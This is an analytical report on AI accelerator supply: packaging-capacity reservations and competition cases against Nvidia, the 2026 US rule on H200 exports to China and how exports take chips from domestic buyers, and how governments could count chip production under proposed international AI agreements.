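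Most reservations have a simpler explanation, which is that unused capacity costs a designer much less than a shortage does. Suppose the accelerators on one packaging wafer earn a designer $340,000 before it pays TSMC $17,000 for the packaging. If the designer must pay for reserved capacity even when it goes unused, it should reserve every wafer it has more than a 5% chance of needing. It will then often have idle capacity, and it would make the same choice if it had no rivals.

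Suppose the designer reserves another 20 wafers a month that it knows it won't need. This costs $340,000 and deprives a rival of 320 accelerators. If the designer sells 960 accelerators a month, raising the price of each by about $355 would cover the cost. That is little more than 1% of a $30,000 price, so hoarding can be profitable even if it hardly affects the market. The reservation would make no sense if the rival could easily get packaging somewhere else.

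If the designer takes the 20 wafers and uses them, the rival loses just as much, but buyers get about as many accelerators as before. Buyers are worse off later if the rival quits the market and leaves them with one seller.

A company can harm rivals more by taking packaging capacity than by bidding up its price, because a rival with no packaging can't ship anything. As Akimitsu explains, a 1% rise in an input's price raises a product's cost by 1% times that input's share of the cost. Packaging was 18% of component spending at the end of 2024, so a 20% increase in its price would raise a rival's component costs by only 3.6%.

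TSMC could refuse to let customers hold capacity they don't use, but it has little reason to refuse if they pay for it. Idle packaging capacity also leaves some N3 wafers without a buyer, though in a shortage TSMC can sell those wafers to a phone maker.

France faces a similar problem with electricity. Umberto Berkani, who heads investigations at France's competition authority, told a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that data-centre developers reserving too much grid power was a major risk to competition (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 37*, 2026). He added that the practice would be illegal only if a dominant company was involved. The grid operator and the energy regulator are therefore introducing checks. Developers must show that they hold the land before reserving power, and officials will periodically review whether projects are advancing. A foundry could similarly release a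 customer's packaging slots if the customer's logic dies or memory won't be ready in time.

### How a shortage helps rivals

A long queue also gives buyers a reason to try other suppliers. Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028, Tesla has given Samsung some of its chip work, and Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of accelerator. TrendForce reports that Intel is using its American plants to attract packaging customers.

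Most of these moves change who designs the accelerators more than who makes them. A developer that switches from Nvidia to TPUs, Trainium or AMD still depends on TSMC, since all four use its N3 process. The accelerator market can therefore become less concentrated while the foundry market stays as concentrated as before.

Even the Intel booking would have a limited effect. At 16 packages per wafer, 3 million TPUs are equivalent to about 190,000 CoWoS wafers. If TSMC is processing 2.4 million wafers a year by then and would otherwise have 90% of the market, the booking lowers its share to 84% and the index from 8,100 to about 7,100. But designers may well send Intel more work once a large customer has shown that Intel's packaging is reliable.

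High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the best evidence that a shortage doesn't necessarily protect the leading supplier. Samsung caught up with SK hynix in HBM while every maker was sold out, because buyers badly wanted another qualified source. Foundries can't overtake each other that quickly, because moving a chip to a different foundry means redesigning it.

Nvidia's share could rise or fall when supply eases, because rationing may have hidden demand for its rivals' chips as well as its own.

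### Competition inquiries into Nvidia

The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia's broader practices for years. *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) reported in October that the department was also reviewing Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* mentions concerns about pressure on customers. Nvidia had also licensed technology from Groq, a designer of AI chips, and hired its founder. *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials wanted to know whether Nvidia had chosen that form of deal to avoid a merger review.

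Seyfferth (2026), in *Semafor*, relayed a report in November that three Justice Department matters, including an antitrust inquiry, could affect Nvidia. This information all comes from the press, and the department normally doesn't confirm open investigations. The long-running investigation of Nvidia's practices seems the most likely of the three to examine how the company allocates scarce chips.

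France has gone further in public. In September 2023 its competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, announced a surprise inspection of a company in the graphics card sector. It didn't name the company, which press reports identified as Nvidia, and it stressed that an inspection doesn't imply guilt. In 2024 the authority published a study of generative AI that discussed the risk of abuse by chip suppliers and named Nvidia's CUDA software, as heise's *France wants to take action against Nvidia's AI dominance* reported. The authority's slides from July 2026 still listed the graphics card investigation (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026). That month Berkani said the investigation was "nearing the end" but gave no date for a ruling, according to *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026).

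Berkani told the parliamentary inquiry that French law allows a company to hold a dominant position won on merit, but not to use it to distort competition. He also said that when three companies share 80% of a market, it is hard to prove that any one of them is dominant. That would make a case against a large cloud company harder than one against Nvidia. His authority has just over 120 investigators for the whole economy.

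The European Commission unconditionally approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which makes GPU management software, in December 2024. The decision covers only that merger, so the Commission can still act against Nvidia's conduct. Berkani said the Commission was also considering whether to extend the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for large platforms, to cloud services. Those rules would affect Nvidia's largest customers more directly than Nvidia.

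China is the only one of the four to have announced a finding against Nvidia. When its regulator approved Nvidia's $7 billion purchase of the networking firm Mellanox in 2020, it set seven conditions, two of them secret. Nvidia had to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and equal terms and keep its products compatible with rivals' hardware. In September 2025 the regulator said a preliminary investigation had found that Nvidia had violated those conditions and China's antimonopoly law, and that it would investigate further, according to Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025).

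The regulator had published no final conclusions by 3 December 2026, and the conditions still applied (Stan, 2026, *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China's Mellanox approval*). Nvidia says the preliminary findings concern its compliance with American export controls, which force it to sell weaker chips in China. If so, the case shows little about whether Nvidia has shut out rivals. John Moolenaar, the lawmaker in Stan's headline, says Nvidia also agreed to keep critical technology outside the United States, but he hasn't said which technology. Such a promise would serve industrial policy more than competition.

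Akimitsu argues that antitrust law can't reach the most concentrated parts of the supply chain, because they are in foreign or state hands. This seems too strong, since China set conditions on Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, although Nvidia is American and Mellanox was Israeli. In 2005 Samsung and Hynix (now SK hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices, and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million. Authorities can punish foreign companies that sell in their markets, but the more serious limit is probably that they can't create a competitor to match TSMC.

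The Autorité de la concurrence (2026) named computing power in its annual report as one of the key resources whose concentration could shape markets for years. It has put the subject on the agenda for a December 2026 meeting of G7 competition authorities in Paris.

### Start-ups, universities and smaller countries

In early 2026 SemiAnalysis asked every neocloud it knew for a small cluster of GPUs and found none available. This is one company's experience, but SemiAnalysis knows the industry well and arranges rental deals, so a start-up with fewer contacts is unlikely to have done better.

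More neoclouds may not mean more capacity for small customers. Only about $15 billion of Nscale's reported contracts is with customers other than Microsoft and Anthropic, and a provider with two customers that large has little reason to take an order for 50 GPUs.

Universities often have fixed research budgets, so higher rental prices for accelerators reduce how much computing they get. A $500,000 grant would have paid for about 34 H100s for a year at the one-year contract price of October 2025, but only 24 at the March 2026 price. A cloud company can pass the same increase on to its customers, but a university lab has to run fewer or smaller experiments.

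Smaller countries have trouble getting GPUs because their orders matter little to the seller. Amazon plans to deploy 250,000 Nvidia GPUs a quarter, so a national research computer with 5,000 GPUs equals less than two days of Amazon's deliveries. A first-come, first-served queue would protect these countries if they order early and have a building ready, but public tenders and budget votes make both difficult.

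By the same arithmetic, large buyers would have to give up very little to help small ones. If Amazon gave up 1% of its planned GPUs, that would free 2,500 every quarter. A government could negotiate a small reserve of this kind, or buy computing time in bulk for its universities, without first winning a competition case.

### Telling preference, efficiency and exclusion apart

A high market share can mean that buyers prefer a company's chips, that the company planned and produced better than its rivals, or that it has shut rivals out. Different evidence would support each explanation.

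| Evidence | Buyers prefer its chips | It planned better | It shuts rivals out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved capacity | Mostly in use | Sometimes idle, then released | Stays idle while rivals ask for it |
| Exclusivity terms | Not needed | Limited to projects it helps to fund | Long, and cover many large buyers |
| Buying a rival's chip as well | No penalty | No penalty beyond smaller volume discounts | Later delivery or worse prices |
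| Share after supply eases | Stays high | Falls as rivals catch up | Stays high until the terms end |

Idle capacity alone is weak evidence, because packaging is cheap enough to make large reserves sensible. An investigator should look at months when the designer knew well in advance that it wouldn't need its slots. If it had reserved them as insurance, it would gladly pass them on and recover its $17,000 per wafer. Paying to keep them empty while a rival had dies waiting to be packaged would be hard to explain as insurance.

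Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus includes a near-exclusivity term. Nvidia can argue that it deserves the business because it is taking a large risk, but a rival with an equally good chip and a smaller balance sheet couldn't match the offer. Rivals still have plenty of other customers if only one campus has such terms, but they wouldn't if most large developers agreed to similar ones.

A discount can hide a penalty for buying from a competitor. Suppose chip A costs $30,000, and a buyer of 100 gets 5% off if it buys only A, for a total of $2.85 million. If it replaces ten of the As with chip B, it loses the discount and pays $2.7 million for the other 90. To keep the buyer's total from rising, B's maker can charge at most $15,000 per chip, while A costs $28,500 with the discount. Nvidia doesn't publish its discounts, but a competition authority can demand the contracts.

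In a shortage, Nvidia could penalize buyers that also use AMD chips by making them wait longer. Suppose ten such buyers wait 40 weeks for Nvidia GPUs and ten others wait 30. Nvidia may be punishing the first group, or those buyers may have turned to AMD because their wait was already long. To tell which, an investigator needs to check whether their delivery dates slipped after Nvidia learned of their AMD orders, compared with the delivery dates of other buyers who ordered at the same time and had data centres ready.

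TrendForce expects the packaging shortage to ease slightly by 2027, which may give analysts their first chance to see how market shares change as supply loosens. If Google's TPU output then grows much faster than Nvidia's output, a lack of packaging was probably holding Google back. If it doesn't, buyers may simply prefer Nvidia, but an analyst would first have to check that Google wasn't short of N3 wafers or memory instead.

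## Deciding whether exports take chips from domestic buyers

If Nvidia sells 100,000 accelerators to Chinese companies, the number available to American buyers may fall by 100,000, by less, or not at all. An official deciding whether to license the sale needs to know which. That depends on which input limits production and what suppliers would otherwise have done with the parts.

### The January 2026 rule

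On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X, to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses sensitive exports, put this into effect on 15 January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau previously presumed it would refuse applications to export these chips to China, but now reviews them case by case.

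To qualify, a chip must mainly have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, while Blackwell chips such as the B200 are well over the limit. The new treatment covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first.

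The exporter must certify three things about domestic supply:

- The exports won't delay any existing or new order from an American customer for any of the exporter's advanced chips for use in the United States, allowing for normal lead times.
- The exports won't use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for American end users.
- Total exports of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States.

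The first condition protects orders for Blackwell and Rubin as well as for the H200. If H200 exports use memory that Nvidia needs for an American customer's Rubins, the exporter can't truthfully certify that it meets this condition. The second condition also protects chips from other designers, such as AMD and Google, but it covers only foundry capacity, which doesn't include memory and might not include packaging.

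The volume limit is a poor measure of displacement. It compares exports with all American shipments since the product went on sale. A company that had shipped 2 million H200s to American customers by the start of 2026 could export 1 million that year, even if American buyers were desperate for more. (The rule's introduction counts units and its legal text counts TPP. For a single product the two give the same answer, but they could differ if one application covered several chips.)

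An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment to confirm the chips' specifications, but no outsider has to check the supply claims. The exporter provides supporting data, and the bureau promises to confirm the relevant parts routinely by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. The bureau expected about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. Such estimates are often formulaic, but 17 minutes isn't enough to describe a supply chain. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

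### Approvals and deliveries

According to licence records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), the bureau approved exports of more than 879,000 chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had requested. If all the approved chips were the same product, the volume limit would require American customers to have received at least 1.76 million units of that product.

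The US has approved far more chips for China than have reached it. US records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former official, said that over 30% of the chips "sent to China" had gone to companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. His percentage seems to describe approvals rather than shipments, because the approvals for four listed companies in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) add up to 272,000 chips, or 31% of all the chips approved.

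Deliveries were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wanted companies to rely less on American technology. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026).

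Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $30,000 per chip, that is 80,000 H200s. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would have cost $18 billion at that price, so Nvidia can't have recorded the sale of most of them in that quarter, and it may still have owned them. In November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

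The bureau tightened other controls the same week. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the main changes, none of which alters the January certification about domestic supply. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre, wherever it is, that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing (about 760 H200s) to companies based in China and certain other countries. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

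### The GAIN AI Act and the bill that followed

U.S. senators had proposed a stricter test in the *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, which would have required exporters to certify that Americans had priority in buying advanced chips. According to Technology Magazine's *Why is Nvidia Opposing the GAIN AI Act?*, it applied to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, so it would have easily covered the H200.

Under the Senate version, as Mondaq summarises it, the exporter would certify that it had offered the chips to Americans first, that it had no backlog of American requests, and that it did not expect the export to create one. It would also certify that foreign customers were not getting better terms and would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside the customers' home market. The offer to Americans would have to be public for at least 15 business days, and buyers who could complete the purchase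 quickly would get preference (ExecutiveGov's *Senate Bipartisan Bill Proposes US Access to Advanced AI Chips*).

A public offer is a better test than an order book, because a buyer who accepts it has to pay. Banning exports by any firm with a backlog is much worse. A firm that starts each accelerator only when an order arrives always has a backlog, so it could never export, even if it had spare capacity and its exports would take no chips from domestic buyers.

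The House Select Committee on the CCP's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) also left out most foreign sales, because it required a licence only for buyers in, or controlled from, a "country of concern", a group of about two dozen countries that includes China. An accelerator sold to France uses as much memory as one sold to China, so the limited coverage makes sense as security policy but not as a way to protect American supply.

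The Senate put the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defence bill, but the House did not (Brookings, *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*). Congress left it out of the final law that December. In July 2026 lawmakers added a different measure, the AI OVERWATCH Act, to the next defence bill, and Nvidia and AMD lobbied against it (Mills 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). The measure would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. On 3 December the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to keep it in the bill (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), but Congress had not yet passed it. With a ban, officials don't have to estimate how many chips exports take from domestic buyers, because the ban applies whether or not Americans want the chips.

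### Calculating displacement

When an exported chip and a domestic one share a limiting input, a first estimate is

domestic loss = chips exported × (input per exported chip ÷ input per domestic chip) × domestic share

The domestic share is the part of the freed input that would go into chips for domestic buyers. The estimate can't exceed what the other inputs allow, because the scarcest input limits total chip production.

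An H200 has one logic die, made on a process in TSMC's 5-nanometre family, and 141 GB of HBM. A Rubin has two N3 dies and 288 GB of HBM. Suppose Nvidia exports 100,000 H200s in a month, and 60% of all Rubins go to American buyers.

The H200 exports don't take chips from American buyers. Those buyers want only Rubins, and the supply of N3 wafers limits how many Nvidia can make. H200s use no N3 wafers, so cancelling the exports would free memory and packaging but wouldn't provide any more Rubin dies. The exported H200s need about 2,200 older wafers, at 45 good dies each. TSMC could in principle convert the tools that process those wafers to N3, but 2,200 wafers is only 0.2% of a year's N3 output.

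**Partial displacement.** As in the earlier example, Nvidia has enough logic that month for 224,000 Rubins and, after the exports, enough memory for 200,000. The exported H200s contain 14.1 million GB of memory, enough for another 49,000 Rubins. Without the exports, Nvidia would have enough memory for 249,000 Rubins but still only enough logic for 224,000. The exports therefore reduce Rubin production by 24,000, and American buyers get 14,400 fewer.

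**Full displacement** occurs if American buyers have firm, unfilled orders for at least 100,000 H200s and Nvidia sends its whole stock to China. Each exported chip then leaves an American buyer one chip short.

| Case | Limit on American supply | Output lost to exports | American buyers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N3 wafers | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | Memory, then N3 wafers | 24,000 Rubins | 14,400 Rubins |
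| Full | Finished H200s | 100,000 H200s | 100,000 H200s |

Counting chips understates the loss to American buyers in the partial case. If one Rubin has the computing power of eight H200s, 14,400 Rubins are equivalent to about 115,000 H200s, so American buyers lose more computing power than China gains.

Nvidia can't move finished memory stacks from the H200 to Rubin, because the H200 uses HBM3E and Rubin uses the newer HBM4. Memory makers could have used the same DRAM wafers for HBM4, but only if they had changed their plans months earlier. Those wafers would also have produced less memory. If HBM3E takes three times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM for the same capacity, and HBM4 takes four times as much, the wafers used for the H200s' memory would make enough HBM4 for about 37,000 Rubins, not 49,000. In the partial case this doesn't change the result, because logic still limits production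 to 224,000.

H200s for China and Rubin chips may not share much packaging capacity either. If the Amkor lines that package the H200s can't handle Rubin, cancelling the H200 work would not produce any more Rubin chips.

Blackwell, by contrast, uses two dies from the same family of processes as the H200's single die. If logic limits Blackwell output, 100,000 H200s displace up to 50,000 Blackwells. AsiaOne reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards for over $35 billion. The cards are less powerful and comply with the export limits, so the H200 certification probably doesn't apply to them. If each contains one large die from the 5-nanometre family, the order uses as many dies as 1.5 million Blackwells.

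The full case is the closest fit for many of the H200s that Nvidia hoped to send to China in 2026. Nvidia already held about 700,000 finished H200s at the end of 2025, so exporting them would take chips from domestic buyers only if those buyers wanted H200s.

Some American buyers probably wanted the H200s, and neither the United States nor China was using the ones waiting in Hong Kong. At Ornn's April rental price of $3.15 an hour, an H200 rented all year brings in about $27,600, close to the $30,000 purchase price assumed here. That would attract a cloud company with spare power, but a company without it would keep its electricity for newer chips, which do more work per kilowatt. An extra 700,000 H200s would also have pushed rents down. American buyers might therefore have taken a large part of the stock, but perhaps not all of it at the full price.

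### How a seller's certificate can mislead

Inflated orders can make harmless exports look harmful. Suppose Nvidia has 120 H200s, and American buyers want 100 but have ordered 150 because they expect rationing. Nvidia could export 20 and still give American buyers all the chips they want, but their orders already exceed its supply by 30, so it can't certify that no order will be late. If cancelling is free, an American cloud company could even order chips just to keep them from a Chinese competitor.

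A seller can more easily arrange the opposite error. Suppose American buyers want 130 H200s and Nvidia has 120. It accepts American orders for 90, turns the rest away and sells 30 to China. It delivers every accepted order on time and has no backlog, so its certificate looks accurate. But American buyers are 40 chips short, instead of the 10 they would have been short without the exports.

A seller can turn buyers away without openly refusing them, by quoting delivery dates so distant that they give up. The rule's allowance for normal lead times also weakens it as a shortage drags on, because a 12-month wait can come to seem normal.

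The 25% charge gives the seller some reason to favour American buyers. If the seller pays the charge itself and an H200 sells for $30,000, it keeps $22,500 from a Chinese sale. A Chinese buyer would have to pay $40,000 for the seller to keep as much as it would from an American sale. Some might pay that, since by the end of October the price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan.

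### Evidence an agency could require

The bureau could use production dates to tell the cases apart quickly. If Nvidia finished the chips before it applied for a licence, the bureau would need to ask only about American demand for that model. For chips not yet made, it would need to know which manufacturing process, memory generation and packaging line they would use.

Suppliers should give some of this evidence directly. Nvidia can say what it would do with a freed packaging slot, but only TSMC knows whether the slot would go to Nvidia, Google or a customer outside the United States. Memory makers could state how long it would take to switch a production line to HBM4. The bureau would have to protect this information because it would include the production plans of competing companies.

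To measure demand, the bureau could require the seller to log every request from an American buyer, including the ones it declined, along with the delivery dates it quoted. It could then contact a sample of the buyers and give less weight to orders that fail the earlier checks.

A trial sale would be better evidence than any log. Suppose Nvidia wants to export 100,000 H200s and first offers 10,000 to American buyers for three weeks, at the price the Chinese buyers have agreed to, less the 25% charge, with payment on acceptance. If Americans buy only 1,000, displacement is probably small. If they buy all 10,000, they may want more, so the bureau should order a larger trial. Nvidia must also offer prompt delivery in the trial, because buyers may refuse old chips that will arrive after newer ones.

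The bureau could issue licences in batches and, after each batch, compare promised and actual delivery dates for American customers. It would have to allow for other causes of delay, such as faulty memory chips.

### The arguments over exports

Supporters of the GAIN AI Act say that exports reduce domestic supply. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that because supply was short, "every advanced chip sold abroad is a chip the U.S. cannot use" (Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*). This is true of a finished chip that an American would have bought, but generally not of an H200 that shares no scarce input with the chips Americans want. It can also understate the loss when exports use memory that would have gone into Rubins.

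Many supporters of tighter controls worry more about China's military and its AI developers than about how soon American buyers get their chips. An official who finds that exports don't take chips from domestic buyers can still refuse a licence on security grounds. Keeping the questions of supply and security separate prevents officials from justifying a security decision with a weak argument about supply.

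Nvidia opposed the act in 2025, saying that Nvidia never deprived American customers in order to serve the rest of the world. That claim is hard to test without seeing the requests Nvidia declined. Huang also made a broader argument, telling Patel that conceding the Chinese market "is a disservice to our country," as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Kessler defended the January rule in similar terms, saying in a Bureau of Industry and Security announcement that controlled H200 sales would strengthen America's "technology ecosystem". If Chinese developers keep writing software for Nvidia chips, American companies may benefit for years. But an official could accept that benefit while admitting that exports will make some Americans wait longer for chips.

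CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* calls the act protectionism and warns that Chinese chipmakers are rapidly adding capacity and may soon compete worldwide. A foreign buyer that could lose its chips to an American buyer at the last moment would have good reason to look for another supplier. The tripled price of H200 servers suggests Chinese chips were not yet an adequate substitute for every buyer in 2026, though Beijing's import limits also raised the price.

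Licensed sales to China have so far been small, which weakens another argument for exports, that foreign sales pay for new factories that later serve Americans too. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of these sales was about 2% of its data-centre revenue that quarter. If Nvidia had given all of it to TSMC, it would have covered about 4% of TSMC's 2026 capital budget, and TSMC said it was short of tools, not money.

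The argument could be right over a longer period. Suppose exports cost American buyers 10,000 accelerators this year but lead a memory maker to add a line that gives those buyers 4,000 more a year from the third year. They would make up the loss halfway through the fifth year, but would have less computing in the meantime. The memory maker would want several years of firm orders before building that line, but Nvidia's licensed trade with China stopped within a year of the January rule, and either government could have ended it sooner.

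## Using production limits to monitor and control computing power

Export licences apply to finished accelerators, which can go to thousands of buyers. A government can also act earlier, at the few factories that make the parts.

Governments treat computing power as a strategic resource because developers need huge numbers of accelerators to train the most capable AI models and run them for many users. Many later proposals build on the argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, but accelerators are physical objects that a government can find, count and withhold. Thousands of them in one place draw a lot of power, their speed is easy to measure, and very few companies can make them. A government could use these properties to learn who can build powerful systems, direct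 computing towards work it favours, or cut off developers who break the rules. Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which of these policies would be desirable.

A shortage makes it easier to count how many accelerators are being made. When factories run at full capacity, their capacity is a good estimate of their output. The supply of the scarcest input also limits how many accelerators anyone could make in secret, as long as the monitor has counted stockpiles of that input.

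### What a monitor could count at each stage

| Stage | What to count | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines and their hours of use | Chips made with older machines, and whether a machine prints phone or AI chips |
| Logic | Wafers started and dies that pass testing | Dies made earlier, and good dies reported as scrap |
| HBM | Stacks shipped to each customer | Stockpiles, and accelerators that use other memory |
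| Packaging | Finished accelerators, each with a serial number | Unknown packaging lines, and whatever happens after delivery |

ASML makes every EUV machine, so a monitor could start from one company's sales records. If a machine prints 80,000 layers a month and an N3 wafer needs 20 of them, one missing machine could print 4,000 wafers a month, enough for about 90,000 two-die accelerators. But the machine is the size of a bus and depends on ASML for parts and service, so it would be hard to hide and keep running. Counting machines also gives early warning, because they are delivered long before the chips they make.

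At the logic stage, a dishonest foundry could hide output by understating its yield. If 10,000 wafers have a true yield of 70% and the foundry reports 50%, it can conceal 128,000 good dies, enough for 64,000 accelerators. So inspectors would have to count wafers, watch the testing and check the scrap.

HBM is a useful marker of AI accelerator production because few other products need so much of it. Small errors in tracking it still matter, since 1% of the industry's 2026 HBM would be enough for about 150,000 Nvidia Rubin GPUs.

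A monitor can compare the separate counts at the packaging stage. Suppose a packaging plant reports making 200,000 accelerators in a month, which requires 400,000 dies and 1.6 million memory stacks. If the foundry shipped 448,000 dies and the memory makers shipped 1.7 million stacks, then 48,000 dies and 100,000 stacks are unexplained. At most 12,500 accelerators could have been built from the missing parts, because there are only enough stacks for that many. The parts may also be sitting in a warehouse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes inventory audits, records of every transfer between companies, and inspections of chip factories.

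None of these counts shows what happens to an accelerator after it leaves the factory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on governments being able to verify who uses a chip, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted users from renting the same computing online. The controls don't provide any of these abilities.

### What proposed agreements ask for

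*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven would register where chips are, and six would track their production. Only three include factory inspections, and two would cap production.

One of the strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Its article on production would:

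- track AI chips from the making of HBM and logic dies through packaging, sale and installation;
- halt production at any factory that inspectors can't monitor;
- require the consensus of the treaty's executive council for any sale of chipmaking tools, even between members;
- let the council limit annual production to replacements and modest growth.

The draft is stricter about tools than about chips because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while a country that built a chip industry and then left the treaty could keep making chips for much longer.

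A production limit would have to be set in computing power rather than number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a worldwide total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If each chip lasts five years, replacing them takes about 4 million chips a year. But if each new chip is eight times as powerful as the one it replaces, the world's computing power would grow eightfold in five years even though the number of chips stayed the same.

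Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist and that China has its own emerging supply chain. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, is another difficulty because its legal status is disputed. They suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and accept inspections, much as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If tracking proved infeasible, they would consider a ban on all new AI chips, even though that would also prevent harmless uses of those chips.

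Koopmanschap and Barten expect control of new production to remain effective for longer than the search for existing chips. They think a secret factory can't make frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex to hide. Existing chips are much easier to hide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that further work would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Satellites can usually detect a data centre with 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment, but a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

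The comparison covers only technical feasibility, not legal and commercial obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. These omissions matter a great deal for factory inspections, because verifying TSMC's yield would give an inspector one of the company's most valuable secrets.

### China as a test case

Since October 2022, American controls have covered chipmaking tools as well as chips, and China's chipmakers can't buy EUV machines. In December 2024, the US government added HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the stack. An HBM3E stack that moves 1,200 gigabytes per second and covers 120 mm² provides 10 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre, five times the limit.

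The tool controls haven't stopped China from making advanced logic. SMIC, its largest foundry, makes 7-nanometre chips by exposing each wafer several times with older machines. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend production ramp* put SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It predicted that SMIC would no longer limit production of Huawei's Ascend accelerators.

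The dies-per-wafer arithmetic supports that prediction. Each Ascend 910C uses two large dies, so if Huawei gets 5% of SMIC's 2026 capacity, with 64 dies per wafer and half of them working, it can make about 576,000 accelerators a year. Podcast Pipeline's *Huawei Ascend production ramp* (2025), a summary of the same research, says that the Chinese memory maker CXMT would produce only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. A monitor who counted only SMIC's wafers would therefore estimate about twice as many accelerators as China could make from its own parts.

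Foreign parts complicate the estimate. According to Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*, Chinese firms had stockpiled about 11.4 million Samsung HBM stacks. Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips* cites an estimate that Huawei obtained nearly 3 million TSMC dies through an intermediary, Sophgo. Each Huawei 910C uses eight stacks and two dies, so the memory would be enough for about 1.4 million chips and the dies for nearly 1.5 million.

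Forecasts of Huawei's output vary partly because forecasters treat these foreign parts differently. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites an estimate of production capacity, while Epoch AI estimates total computing power.

| Estimate | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 910Cs that logic supply allows (Design & Reuse) | Per year | 805,000 |
| 910Cs that Chinese HBM allows (Podcast Pipeline) | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 |
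| Huawei's capacity relative to Nvidia's (*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*) | 2025 | 5.3% |
| The same | 2027 | 2.2% |
| Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's, all HBM (Epoch AI) | 2026 | Under 4% |
| The same, Chinese HBM only | Through 2028 | Around 1% |

The first two rows both come from SemiAnalysis, so they are not independent estimates. Epoch AI's figure for 2026 falls between the 5.3% and the 2.2%, and the lowest estimate assumes Huawei gets no foreign memory. Huawei's share can also fall while its output grows. If Huawei doubled production while Nvidia's grew fivefold, Huawei's share would drop from 5.3% to 2.1%.

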